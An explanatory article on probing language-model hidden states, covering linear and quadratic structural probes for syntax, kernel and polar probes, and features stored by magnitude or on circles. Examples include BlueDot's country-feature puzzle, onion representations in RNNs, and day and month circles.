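A hidden state of 4,096 dimensions meets the milder condition but falls far short of the stricter one. The difference suggests that linear probes on a layer could work for ordinary inputs but fail for some rare combinations of features, although neither formula gives the smallest possible number of dimensions. The worst case still matters when someone searches for inputs that make a probe fail.

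Feature directions in trained networks may not be random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. That overlap could help a decoder on most texts but cause errors on a text about Christmas in July. Vompa says the link between the theory and how language models work is speculative.

Some evidence suggests that nonlinear decoding recovers more from real hidden states. Vompa compared types of sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild hidden states from a few active features. The standard type finds those features in one step, with a linear map and a cutoff. Another type, matching pursuit, picks one feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Replacing hidden states in the language model Qwen3-4B with the rebuilt versions raised the model's loss by 0.100 for the one-step method and by 0.041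 for 32 rounds of matching pursuit. Vompa's own iterative method was barely better than the one-step method after four rounds (0.098) and worse than it after 16 (0.132), so the benefit depends on the algorithm. On an image model, both iterative methods beat the one-step method.

A language model might also decode its own features nonlinearly, over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a suitable algorithm for this. A model that did so could use features packed too densely for a linear probe to read. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which tries to predict a model's errors on combinations of concepts, finds that which measure of overlap is relevant depends on whether the model decodes linearly or nonlinearly.

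All these bounds assume linear representation, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) test in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They show that if each hidden state is a sum of a few features, and the inputs combine features in enough different ways, then the set of features is close to unique. Any smaller set that describes every hidden state exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes should therefore find many of the same features. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. This is some evidence for linear representation, but weaker evidence for linear accessibility, since the theory only assumes that *some* decoder can recover the features.

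### The missing bound for polynomial probes

There appears to be no comparable bound for polynomial probes of a fixed degree. Shi and colleagues compare linear maps, linear maps with an activation function, sparse optimisation and unrestricted decoders, but not polynomials. Garg and colleagues leave more sophisticated decoders, such as two-layer networks, to future work.

A quadratic probe never needs more dimensions than a linear one, and in small cases it can need fewer. For example, when h = f₁ − f₂, the quadratic score (h² + h)/2 equals 1 if only f₁ is on, and 0 if only f₂ or neither is on. This matches the ReLU decoder exactly, whereas the best linear estimate explains only half the variance.

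Garg and colleagues' proof of the lower bound for linear probes does not extend to quadratic probes in any obvious way. A quadratic probe is a linear probe on all products of two coordinates, but the proof does not justify simply replacing d in the bound with the number of those products, about d²/2. It adds up the interference from each active feature separately, whereas multiplying coordinates together also produces a term for every pair of active features, or 190 extra terms when 20 features are active. Those terms could add to the interference, or a well-chosen probe could use them to cancel it. How far quadratic probes reduce the k² requirement is still unknown.

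## Syntax trees and the quadratic structural probe

The best-known quadratic probe extracts the grammatical structure of a sentence. It predicts a relation between two words, and simple algebra shows that a linear score cannot predict this relation.

In dependency grammar, every word except the root is linked to a parent word, and these links form a tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" links directly to "was", so their distance is 1. "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) uses this sentence to explain why a language model might benefit from the tree. Although the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", the text that follows is more likely to be about a chef who needs ingredients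 than about a store that has none.

The tree distances between a sentence's words determine its syntax tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) therefore tested whether a network's hidden states contain all of these distances.

### The squared length of a difference

For two words with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, the structural probe predicts the distance

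‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀA(hᵢ − hⱼ), where A = BᵀB

Here B is a matrix with k rows and d columns, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Hewitt and Manning fitted B to bring this number as close as possible to the tree distance for every pair of words in a sentence. They used the same B for all sentences.

Many papers call this a linear probe, because each of the k coordinates of Bh is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The score itself is quadratic. Multiplied out, it is

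hᵢᵀAhᵢ − 2hᵢᵀAhⱼ + hⱼᵀAhⱼ

and every term contains a product of two entries. If we join the two hidden states end to end, the score is a quadratic polynomial in the result, built as a sum of k squared linear scores. With d = 1,024 and k = 64, B has 65,536 weights, while a full quadratic probe on the 2,048 joined coordinates has 2,100,225 coefficients.

A linear score for two words, u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ + c, cannot be a distance. A distance is zero from a word to itself and the same in both directions. For the score to be zero whenever the two states are equal, v must be −u and c must be 0, which leaves u·(hᵢ − hⱼ). Swapping the words reverses the sign of this score, so it is the same in both directions only if it is always zero.

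Take the sentence "cats chase mice", in which both nouns link to the verb. Suppose the hidden states have three coordinates, the third of which stores something unrelated to the tree:

- cats: (1, 0, 3)
- chase: (0, 0, 0)
- mice: (0, 1, 2)

Let B keep the first two coordinates and drop the third.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
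| chase, mice | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| cats, mice | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Before B, the two nouns are the closest pair. After B, all three distances are right.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better than plain ones, but did not explain why. One possible reason is geometric. If a verb has three dependents, each is 1 link from the verb and 2 links from the other dependents. To match these numbers with plain distances, the verb would have to lie midway between every two dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, each link can have length 1 and its own perpendicular direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) compares BERT's arrangement of words with exact arrangements of this kind, which it calls power-2 embeddings.

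### Trees recovered from ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. They scored it by the percentage of true links it contains, a measure called UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score). They also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the predicted distances ranked all pairs of words. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank.

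| Source of the distances | UUAS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no network | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Averages of those embeddings, weighted by nearness | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| An untrained recurrent layer on those embeddings | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

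The most informative comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the untrained recurrent layer, which can combine words in the same way. The probe recovered 17 percentage points more of the tree from ELMo's layer, so it was not simply learning to parse from any mixture of the words. Much of the rest of ELMo's score is easy to get, though, since linking each word to the next finds almost half of the tree.

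Accuracy stopped improving once the rank k of B reached 64 or 128, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The necessary rank was about the same for all three models.

Hewitt and Manning were testing a strict hypothesis, that one fixed way of measuring distance encodes how far apart *all* pairs of words are in the tree. They were not trying to build the best possible parser, and expected a deep network trained on the same hidden states to do better. Testing such a strict hypothesis also makes the probe's score sensitive to its training objective. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with a parser that has the same small set of parameters, and the parser recovered more links in most of the languages tested. A low UUAS can therefore mean that training produced a poor B, even if a better one exists.

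### Kernels in place of the quadratic form

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason to expect BERT to store syntax in a form that suits this particular probe. They replaced the dot product of Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ with a kernel κ, a function that acts as a dot product in some other, possibly much larger space. The squared distance in that space is

κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ)

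The ordinary dot product, or linear kernel, gives back Hewitt and Manning's probe. White and colleagues tried three others:

- The polynomial kernel is ((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) + c)ⁿ. The squared distance is then a polynomial of degree 2n in the hidden states, so n = 2 gives degree four.
- The sigmoid kernel is tanh(a(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) + b).
- The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart.

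All four probes learn a matrix B of the same size, so extra weights cannot explain a gain. Selectivity did not help compare them, because its control task assigns random labels to single words rather than whole sentences. The probes use the last layer of multilingual BERT, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. The table gives UUAS.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
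| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 41.6 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 44.5 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 61.7 |

The RBF kernel scored highest in every language, 2.6 to 8.4 points above the linear one. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggested that the RBF kernel does well because it resembles BERT's attention, which weights each word in proportion to exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ)/√k) for two learned matrices K and Q. If Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ both have length 1, then ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = 2 − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ), and the RBF kernel becomes proportional to exp((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)/σ²), which has the form of attention with K and Q both equal to B. The match is approximate because real attention uses two different matrices and does not fix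 the lengths of the vectors.

There is a more basic problem with the conclusion. Write D for the original probe's prediction, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². The RBF probe's squared distance is

2 − 2exp(−D/2σ²)

which rises whenever D rises. With the same B, the two probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so they also predict the same tree. The RBF kernel cannot recover any tree that the quadratic form could not, and its higher UUAS must come from training that finds a better B.

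White and colleagues say that training differs because the RBF distance cannot exceed 2 and its gradient vanishes for words that are far apart. Training therefore concentrates on close pairs, which matter most for the tree. They offer this as a partial explanation for why the RBF probe had the best UUAS in every language but the best rank correlation over all pairs in only two.

The polynomial kernel can change how word pairs rank by distance, so it is the better test of whether a higher degree recovers more syntax. It did better than the linear kernel in English and Tamil and worse in the other four languages. Because the polynomial kernel can approximate the linear one arbitrarily closely when c is large and B is small, the worse results must come from the choice of c, the training or overfitting, and do not show that a higher degree recovers less. The experiment leaves open whether BERT's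 encoding of syntax has structure beyond degree two.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce these probes because they found it unclear how White and colleagues had computed the distances. They designed their own, which applies the nonlinear function to each projected word and then takes the distance between the results. On the last layer of BERT-base, their RBF probe recovered 69.71% of links in English, compared with 66.65% for the linear probe. On BERT-large the scores were 60.77% and 60.10%, a difference small enough to be noise.

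As printed, their formula turns each word into a single number, exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²), and the minimum spanning tree of points on a line is always a chain. Chains seem unlikely to match almost 70% of real links, so the code may have applied the function to each coordinate separately. The case for a nonlinear structural probe is therefore weaker than it appears from the six wins in the table.

### Nonsense words and nearby words

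You can guess the subject of "cats chase mice" from the meanings of the words alone. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argued that earlier work had therefore not shown that probes read syntax. They trained probes on ordinary English sentences. In the test sentences, they replaced words with invented ones of the same grammatical form, such as a plural noun for a plural noun, so that the sentences resembled those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The trees stayed the same, so a probe that reads only syntax should have done as well on these as on ordinary sentences.

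All the probes did worse. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation of distances and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored below even the baseline that links each word to the next. They also tested a perceptron probe, which has the same parameters but learns to predict the correct tree rather than all the distances. Its UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but with BERT it still beat the strongest baseline by 20.4 points.

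Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about the language models, because the drop in accuracy may have come from the probes. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences and could have learned to use cues from meaning that the nonsense sentences lacked. Training the probes on nonsense as well would be a fairer test, but the researchers did not have enough invented words to do so. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2024) tested another syntactic probe on nonsense sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Accuracy fell again, but the probe retained most of it. Word meaning evidently helps these probes but does not account for most of what they recover.

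Position in the sentence is another shortcut. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy, but the distance between linked words had a large one. Separating a subject from its verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover. Overall, the probes still did far better than baselines that linked neighbouring words or used the raw hidden states.

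Diego-Simón and colleagues could not tell whether the problem came from the models or the probes. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which may bias B towards short distances. The models may also store syntax in a curved arrangement that B distorts, or they may not fully represent syntax.

A single average hides much of this variation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored each type of link separately on five models. The probe did best on links in fairly fixed expressions, such as a passive verb with its auxiliary, and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency does not explain the ranking, since some of the worst types are as common as some of the best. Most of the differences could be predicted from how far apart the linked words usually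 are and how varied the parent words are in meaning. The second factor fits the Jabberwocky result because it means the geometry of a grammatical relation still depends on which words fill it.

The probe's errors can also be informative. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes with k = 64 on 13 language models and compared questions such as these:

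| Question | Tree distance, lower subject to its verb | Probe's distance, compared with the first question |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | shorter |

The differences were only about 5 to 20% of the distance, but they appeared at most layers of every model. A bias towards nearby words could explain why the distance is longer in "him to eat", but not why it is shorter in "he ate" than in "him eat", since the words are adjacent in both. Chen and Chin interpret the pattern with a theory of grammar in which a clause with a tensed verb forms a tighter unit. The training trees do not mark such units, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

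To test for a causal link, Chen and Chin replaced the hidden state of the main verb ("see", "expect" or "think") with one from another type of question, without changing the words. In 8 of the 13 models, the distance within the lower clause and the distance from "what" to that clause's subject then moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. This shows that the main verb's state affects later hidden states, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' output depends on these distances. They also cite a comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which structural-probe accuracy did not predict how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

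### Direction and type in the polar probe

The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two linked words is the parent, or whether a noun is the subject or the object. The three tree distances between "cats", "chase" and "mice" are the same in "Cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats". Leaving out this information makes the task much simpler. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate that five words can form only 125 trees without directions or labels, but just over a billion with directions and 36 types of link.

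Hewitt and Manning recovered the direction of links with a second probe, which predicts a word's depth (its number of links from the root) as ‖Bh‖². This score is also quadratic, but it uses a single hidden state h and its own matrix B. The shallower of two linked words is the parent. On layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe identified the root in 90.1% of sentences. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the two probes to build directed trees, though these still lacked the type of each link.

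The polar probe reads a link's type, and which of its two words is the parent, from the direction of the vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ), whose squared length the structural probe already uses. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a single matrix B to make squared lengths match tree distances. They also trained it to make the vectors point the same way for links of the same type and be perpendicular for links of different types. Averaging the vectors for each type gives a prototype. To classify a new link, the probe picks the prototype whose line is closest to the link's vector. Whether the vector points the same way as that prototype or the opposite way determines which word the probe labels as the parent.

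The three-word example has this form. After B, the vector from "chase" to "cats" is (1, 0), and the one from "chase" to "mice" is (0, 1). The first can stand for "subject" and the second for "object". In "mice chase cats", the two nouns would swap places, so their directions from the verb would be exchanged but their distances from it would stay the same. Computing the distance requires degree two, but reading the relation type requires only linear scores, because the probe takes the dot product of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) with each fixed prototype and compares the results.

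On English web text, the angle between two links in the polar probe predicted whether they were of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe, 0.80 for the raw hidden states and 0.50 for a polar probe trained on a model with random weights. The new objective did not lower UUAS, and 128 dimensions worked best. At layer 16, the polar probe correctly identified all three of partner, direction and type for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

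Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the score for the raw hidden states reflects parts of speech, since nouns and verbs form separate clusters, so it should be interpreted with some caution. A link from a noun to "the" is easy to label from the two words alone, but telling subjects from objects requires more information. The polar probe shares the structural probe's bias towards nearby words, though its accuracy fell more slowly with distance in the 2025 tests. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns.

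In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) extended the probe from grammar to meaning. They gave language models short descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, ordered variables and social interactions, and the probe had to recover which entities were related and how. They listed the entities in a fixed order at the end of each text and probed the hidden states there, so that the probe could not rely on how close together the entities appeared in the description.

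In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the true structure of about 0.80 for which entities were related and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. With random weights, both correlations were near zero. About 32 dimensions were enough for most of the performance. The probe also worked on entity names absent from its training data, though less accurately, and its scores fell as the number of entities grew.

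Diego-Simón and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They mapped a prototype back into the model's coordinates and added it to the hidden state of the entity that was the correct answer to a question, such as which variable is immediately greater than y. This changed the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. This is evidence that the model uses relations it has just read about, but not evidence that it uses syntax trees.

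Some of the structures cannot fit the polar scheme exactly. A mother's father and a father's mother are different people, but adding the "mother" and "father" vectors gives the same point in either order. Three sisters don't fit either, because each is a sibling of the other two and no single direction can connect all the pairs. On a metro map, the distance between two stops depends on the route along the lines, and a flat space may not be able to reproduce those distances.

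## Features stored on a circle or in the size of a projection

The structural probe is quadratic because it predicts the distance between two words. A yes-or-no feature of a single input can also need a quadratic probe if the network stores the feature in how far the hidden state lies from zero along some direction, rather than in which side of zero it lies on. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, asked entrants to find such a feature.

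### The country feature in BlueDot's puzzle

For a contest, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a network on short texts to predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether a text mentions a food or is a question. At one 64-dimensional layer, the network represents seven of the features with one direction each. Entrants had to identify the eighth, explain how the network represents it, and train a network with an even stranger representation.

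One entrant trained a linear probe and an MLP probe for each of eight features. Both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on seven of them. On the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987.

The entrant then tested simple explanations first. None of 63 logical combinations of two other labels matched the country label on more than 51.2% of texts. To test whether the texts that mention a country form one cluster, the entrant assigned each hidden state to the nearer class average, which was right only 49.5% of the time. Length was more informative, since texts that mention a country tended to have shorter hidden states.

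The entrant therefore fitted a quadratic probe to the first few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most. A quadratic probe on eight components has 45 coefficients, compared with 2,145 on all 64 dimensions.

| Probe for "country" | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.487 |
| Length of the hidden state | 0.79 |
| Quadratic, 2 principal components | 0.86 |
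| Quadratic, 8 principal components | 0.973 |
| Quadratic, about 12 principal components | 0.99 |
| MLP | 0.987 |

### Reading the eigenvalues

An advantage of a quadratic probe over an MLP is that its coefficients describe a shape. For any symmetric matrix A, there are perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, … (the eigenvectors) and numbers λ₁, λ₂, … (the eigenvalues) such that

hᵀAh = λ₁(q₁·h)² + λ₂(q₂·h)² + …

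Each term is the square of one linear score, so a positive eigenvalue raises the probe's score as the hidden state moves away from zero in either direction along its eigenvector, and a negative one lowers it. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the probe's boundary is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). If the signs are mixed, it is more like a saddle. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, with one class in the slab between them.

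The country probe had one positive eigenvalue and seven negative ones. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the next, so the probe's output depended mostly on how close the hidden state was to zero along one axis. That axis alone gave an AUROC of 0.944. The entrant compared this axis with the linear probes for the other seven features and found a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "food" and at most 0.38 with the rest.

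Eigenvalues can mislead because they depend on the scale of each coordinate. If the hidden states barely vary along some axis, the probe may give that axis a large eigenvalue even though it contributes little to the prediction. So the entrant tested the interpretation directly by squaring the linear score for "food". The squared score alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976, about as well as the quadratic probe on eight components. The sign of the food score indicates whether the text mentions a food, and its size indicates whether the text mentions a country.

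A small model with made-up positions shows how one axis can hold both features. Let f be +1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if not, let c be the same for a country, and let s be the position on the axis:

| f | c | s | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 9 |

Both country classes have an average position of zero, so a linear probe has no difference in means to use, but c = (5 − s²)/4 gives the country feature exactly. The position is also s = 2f − fc, a weighted sum of the food feature and its product with the country feature. This explains why another entrant described "country" as an XOR with "food". When that entrant multiplied the position on the axis by the sign of the food feature, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.93. The two labels were nearly independent, with 365 to 386 texts for each of the four combinations,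 so the network was not using a correlation between them.

### How the network reads a distance

A third entrant tested whether the network uses this geometry. They found a plane in which the direction from the centre depended on "food" and "sentiment", and the distance from the centre depended on "country". Moving hidden states towards the centre, with nothing else changed, flipped the network's answer from "no country" to "country" in 82.1% of cases. Moving them outwards flipped it the other way in 99.2% of cases. This shows that the network uses the distance to predict "country". The other seven predictions changed at most 1.2% of the time.

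The next layer makes the distance readable by a linear probe again. In one dimension, two ReLU units are enough, because the distance from zero is ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). In the plane, the 16 most important units each respond on the outer side of a line, and these lines lie in different directions around the centre. The sum of the units' outputs approximates the distance.

A linear copy of the feature also exists just before the puzzle layer's ReLU. It lies almost entirely in 53 units whose values are nearly always negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. A linear probe therefore fails only within a short stretch of the network, and would have detected the feature in the layers on either side.

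BlueDot's network shows that this kind of storage is possible, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces it. Entrants also found it hard to hide a feature from every simple probe. One trained a network to store "country" in a "locker" chosen by three other features, with the opposite value in a paired locker. A linear probe was only 64% accurate, but a quadratic probe reached about 99%. The quadratic probe probably succeeds because it can multiply the difference between the paired lockers by the feature that determines which one holds the true value.

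### Sequence positions stored as magnitudes

Networks can also learn to store information by size without being designed to. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to memorise and then repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and update a single hidden state. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions all repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

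The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, a set of directions that stores the token at that position. To test this, they ran the network on two sequences, copied the values in the subspaces for some positions from one hidden state to the other, and checked whether the network produced the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

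Neither version worked on the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues then looked at the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before:

h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

Here eⱼ is the vector for the token at position j, and the scales sⱼ shrink as j grows. The direction of each term identifies the token, and its size identifies the position. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the terms one at a time, from largest to smallest. The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the term, which leaves the second token's term as the largest.

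To edit an onion, they added sⱼ(e_new − e_old) to the hidden state, with token vectors and scales learned for the purpose. The table compares the accuracy of the three kinds of edit, in per cent, by the number of dimensions:

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
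| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, linear edits almost never worked and magnitude edits usually did. The same search for linear edits succeeded on equally small networks trained without their outputs fed back as inputs, so a weak search method does not explain the failures. A likely cause is lack of space, since giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction for each of nine positions takes 270 directions. An onion representation, which encodes position by magnitude, needs only 30.

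Magnitude edits also worked on the large networks, even though these networks have a linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest this happens because the gates of every network close in order, a pattern that learned scales can imitate. So a successful edit of one type does not prove that the network stores the information only in that form.

Linear and MLP probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-dimensional networks. A probe that subtracts each token before reading the next was about 98% accurate. A simplified example illustrates why peeling matters. Suppose three tokens a, b and c are each +1 or −1, and the hidden state is the single number h = 4a + 2b + c:

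| h | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| b | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| c | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + |

The first token, a, is the sign of h, so a linear probe can read it. The sign of b changes three times along the line and the sign of c seven times. A polynomial in one variable cannot change sign more often than its degree, so a probe would need at least degree three for b and degree seven for c. Peeling needs only simple steps: it reads a, subtracts 4a, reads b, subtracts 2b, and reads c. The real networks have many coordinates, which may lower the degree required, but Csordás and colleagues did not test polynomial probes.

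Onion representations suit a task that retrieves tokens in a fixed order, but they could not serve as a general memory. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn them too, but did not test this.

### Days and months arranged on circles

In large language models, the best-known features that do not fit on a single direction form circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently, and so would a feature for dog breeds that had a separate direction for each breed.

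Engels and colleagues searched for circular features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of vectors. If a feature curves through a plane, the autoencoder tends to represent it with many vectors that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped similar vectors, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result. In GPT-2-small, this revealed the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

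To test whether models use the circles, the researchers needed tasks that depend on days and months. They asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday, or what month is four months from January. The table gives the number of correct answers:

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

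GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the tasks, so a circle is not enough for calendar arithmetic.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a "circular probe" to the hidden state of the word for the day or month. The probe has two linear scores, trained to equal cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day k, with 12 in place of 7 for months. They set the two scores to the values for a different day and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components. In Mistral, they also moved the hidden state to points all over the plane defined by the two scores, and found that the answer depended on the point's angle.

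These edits are good evidence that the model uses the two coordinates to identify the day named in the question, but they do not establish how it computes the answer from that day.

### A straight line for each day

A feature that needs two dimensions need not defeat a linear probe. Place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that day k has coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). A linear probe for day j can use the coordinates of day j as its weights. Its score for day k is then

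cos(2π(k − j)/7)

The score is 1 for day j, 0.62 for its two neighbours and lower for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates day j from the other six. The threshold is a straight line that cuts one corner off a heptagon. With seven such probes, one per day, the highest score identifies the day.

The same construction works for any number of points, but the gap between a point and its neighbours shrinks quickly:

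| Points on the circle | Score of nearest neighbour | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| 12 months | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| 100 years | 0.998 | 0.002 |

With 100 years on one circle, even a little noise would make neighbouring years hard to tell apart. A probe that uses more dimensions could separate them better.

Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on the label. It can detect "weekend" because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle, so one line separates them from the other days. No single line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, and labels that alternate around a circle need a polynomial of higher degree. A linear probe also does poorly at predicting the day's number from 0 to 6, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 between two neighbouring points. The best linear prediction from the circle explains only 66% of the variance in that number,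 even though linear probes can identify every day perfectly.

Lee and colleagues list both the circle of days and onions as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Onions are the more serious exception, because positions in an onion share the same directions and no linear subspace isolates one of them. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

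### Circles that come from word statistics

A circle can also appear in a model that does not do calendar arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the circle of months in simple word embeddings, which are trained only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. In ordinary text, the strength of association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that this symmetry produces circles.

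The four seasons are enough to see how. Suppose the strength of association is 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0.2 between opposite ones. These numbers are invented. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix of associations has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
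| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The embeddings use the eigenvectors as coordinates and give more weight to those with larger eigenvalues. The first eigenvector has the same value for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The next two place the seasons in calendar order on a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For any number of evenly spaced words, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. In text, association falls off smoothly with distance, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and form the most visible circle.

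The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that contained two months. Many other words vary with the season, and their associations with each month are enough to recover the order of the months. The predicted shapes also matched the hidden states of large language models.

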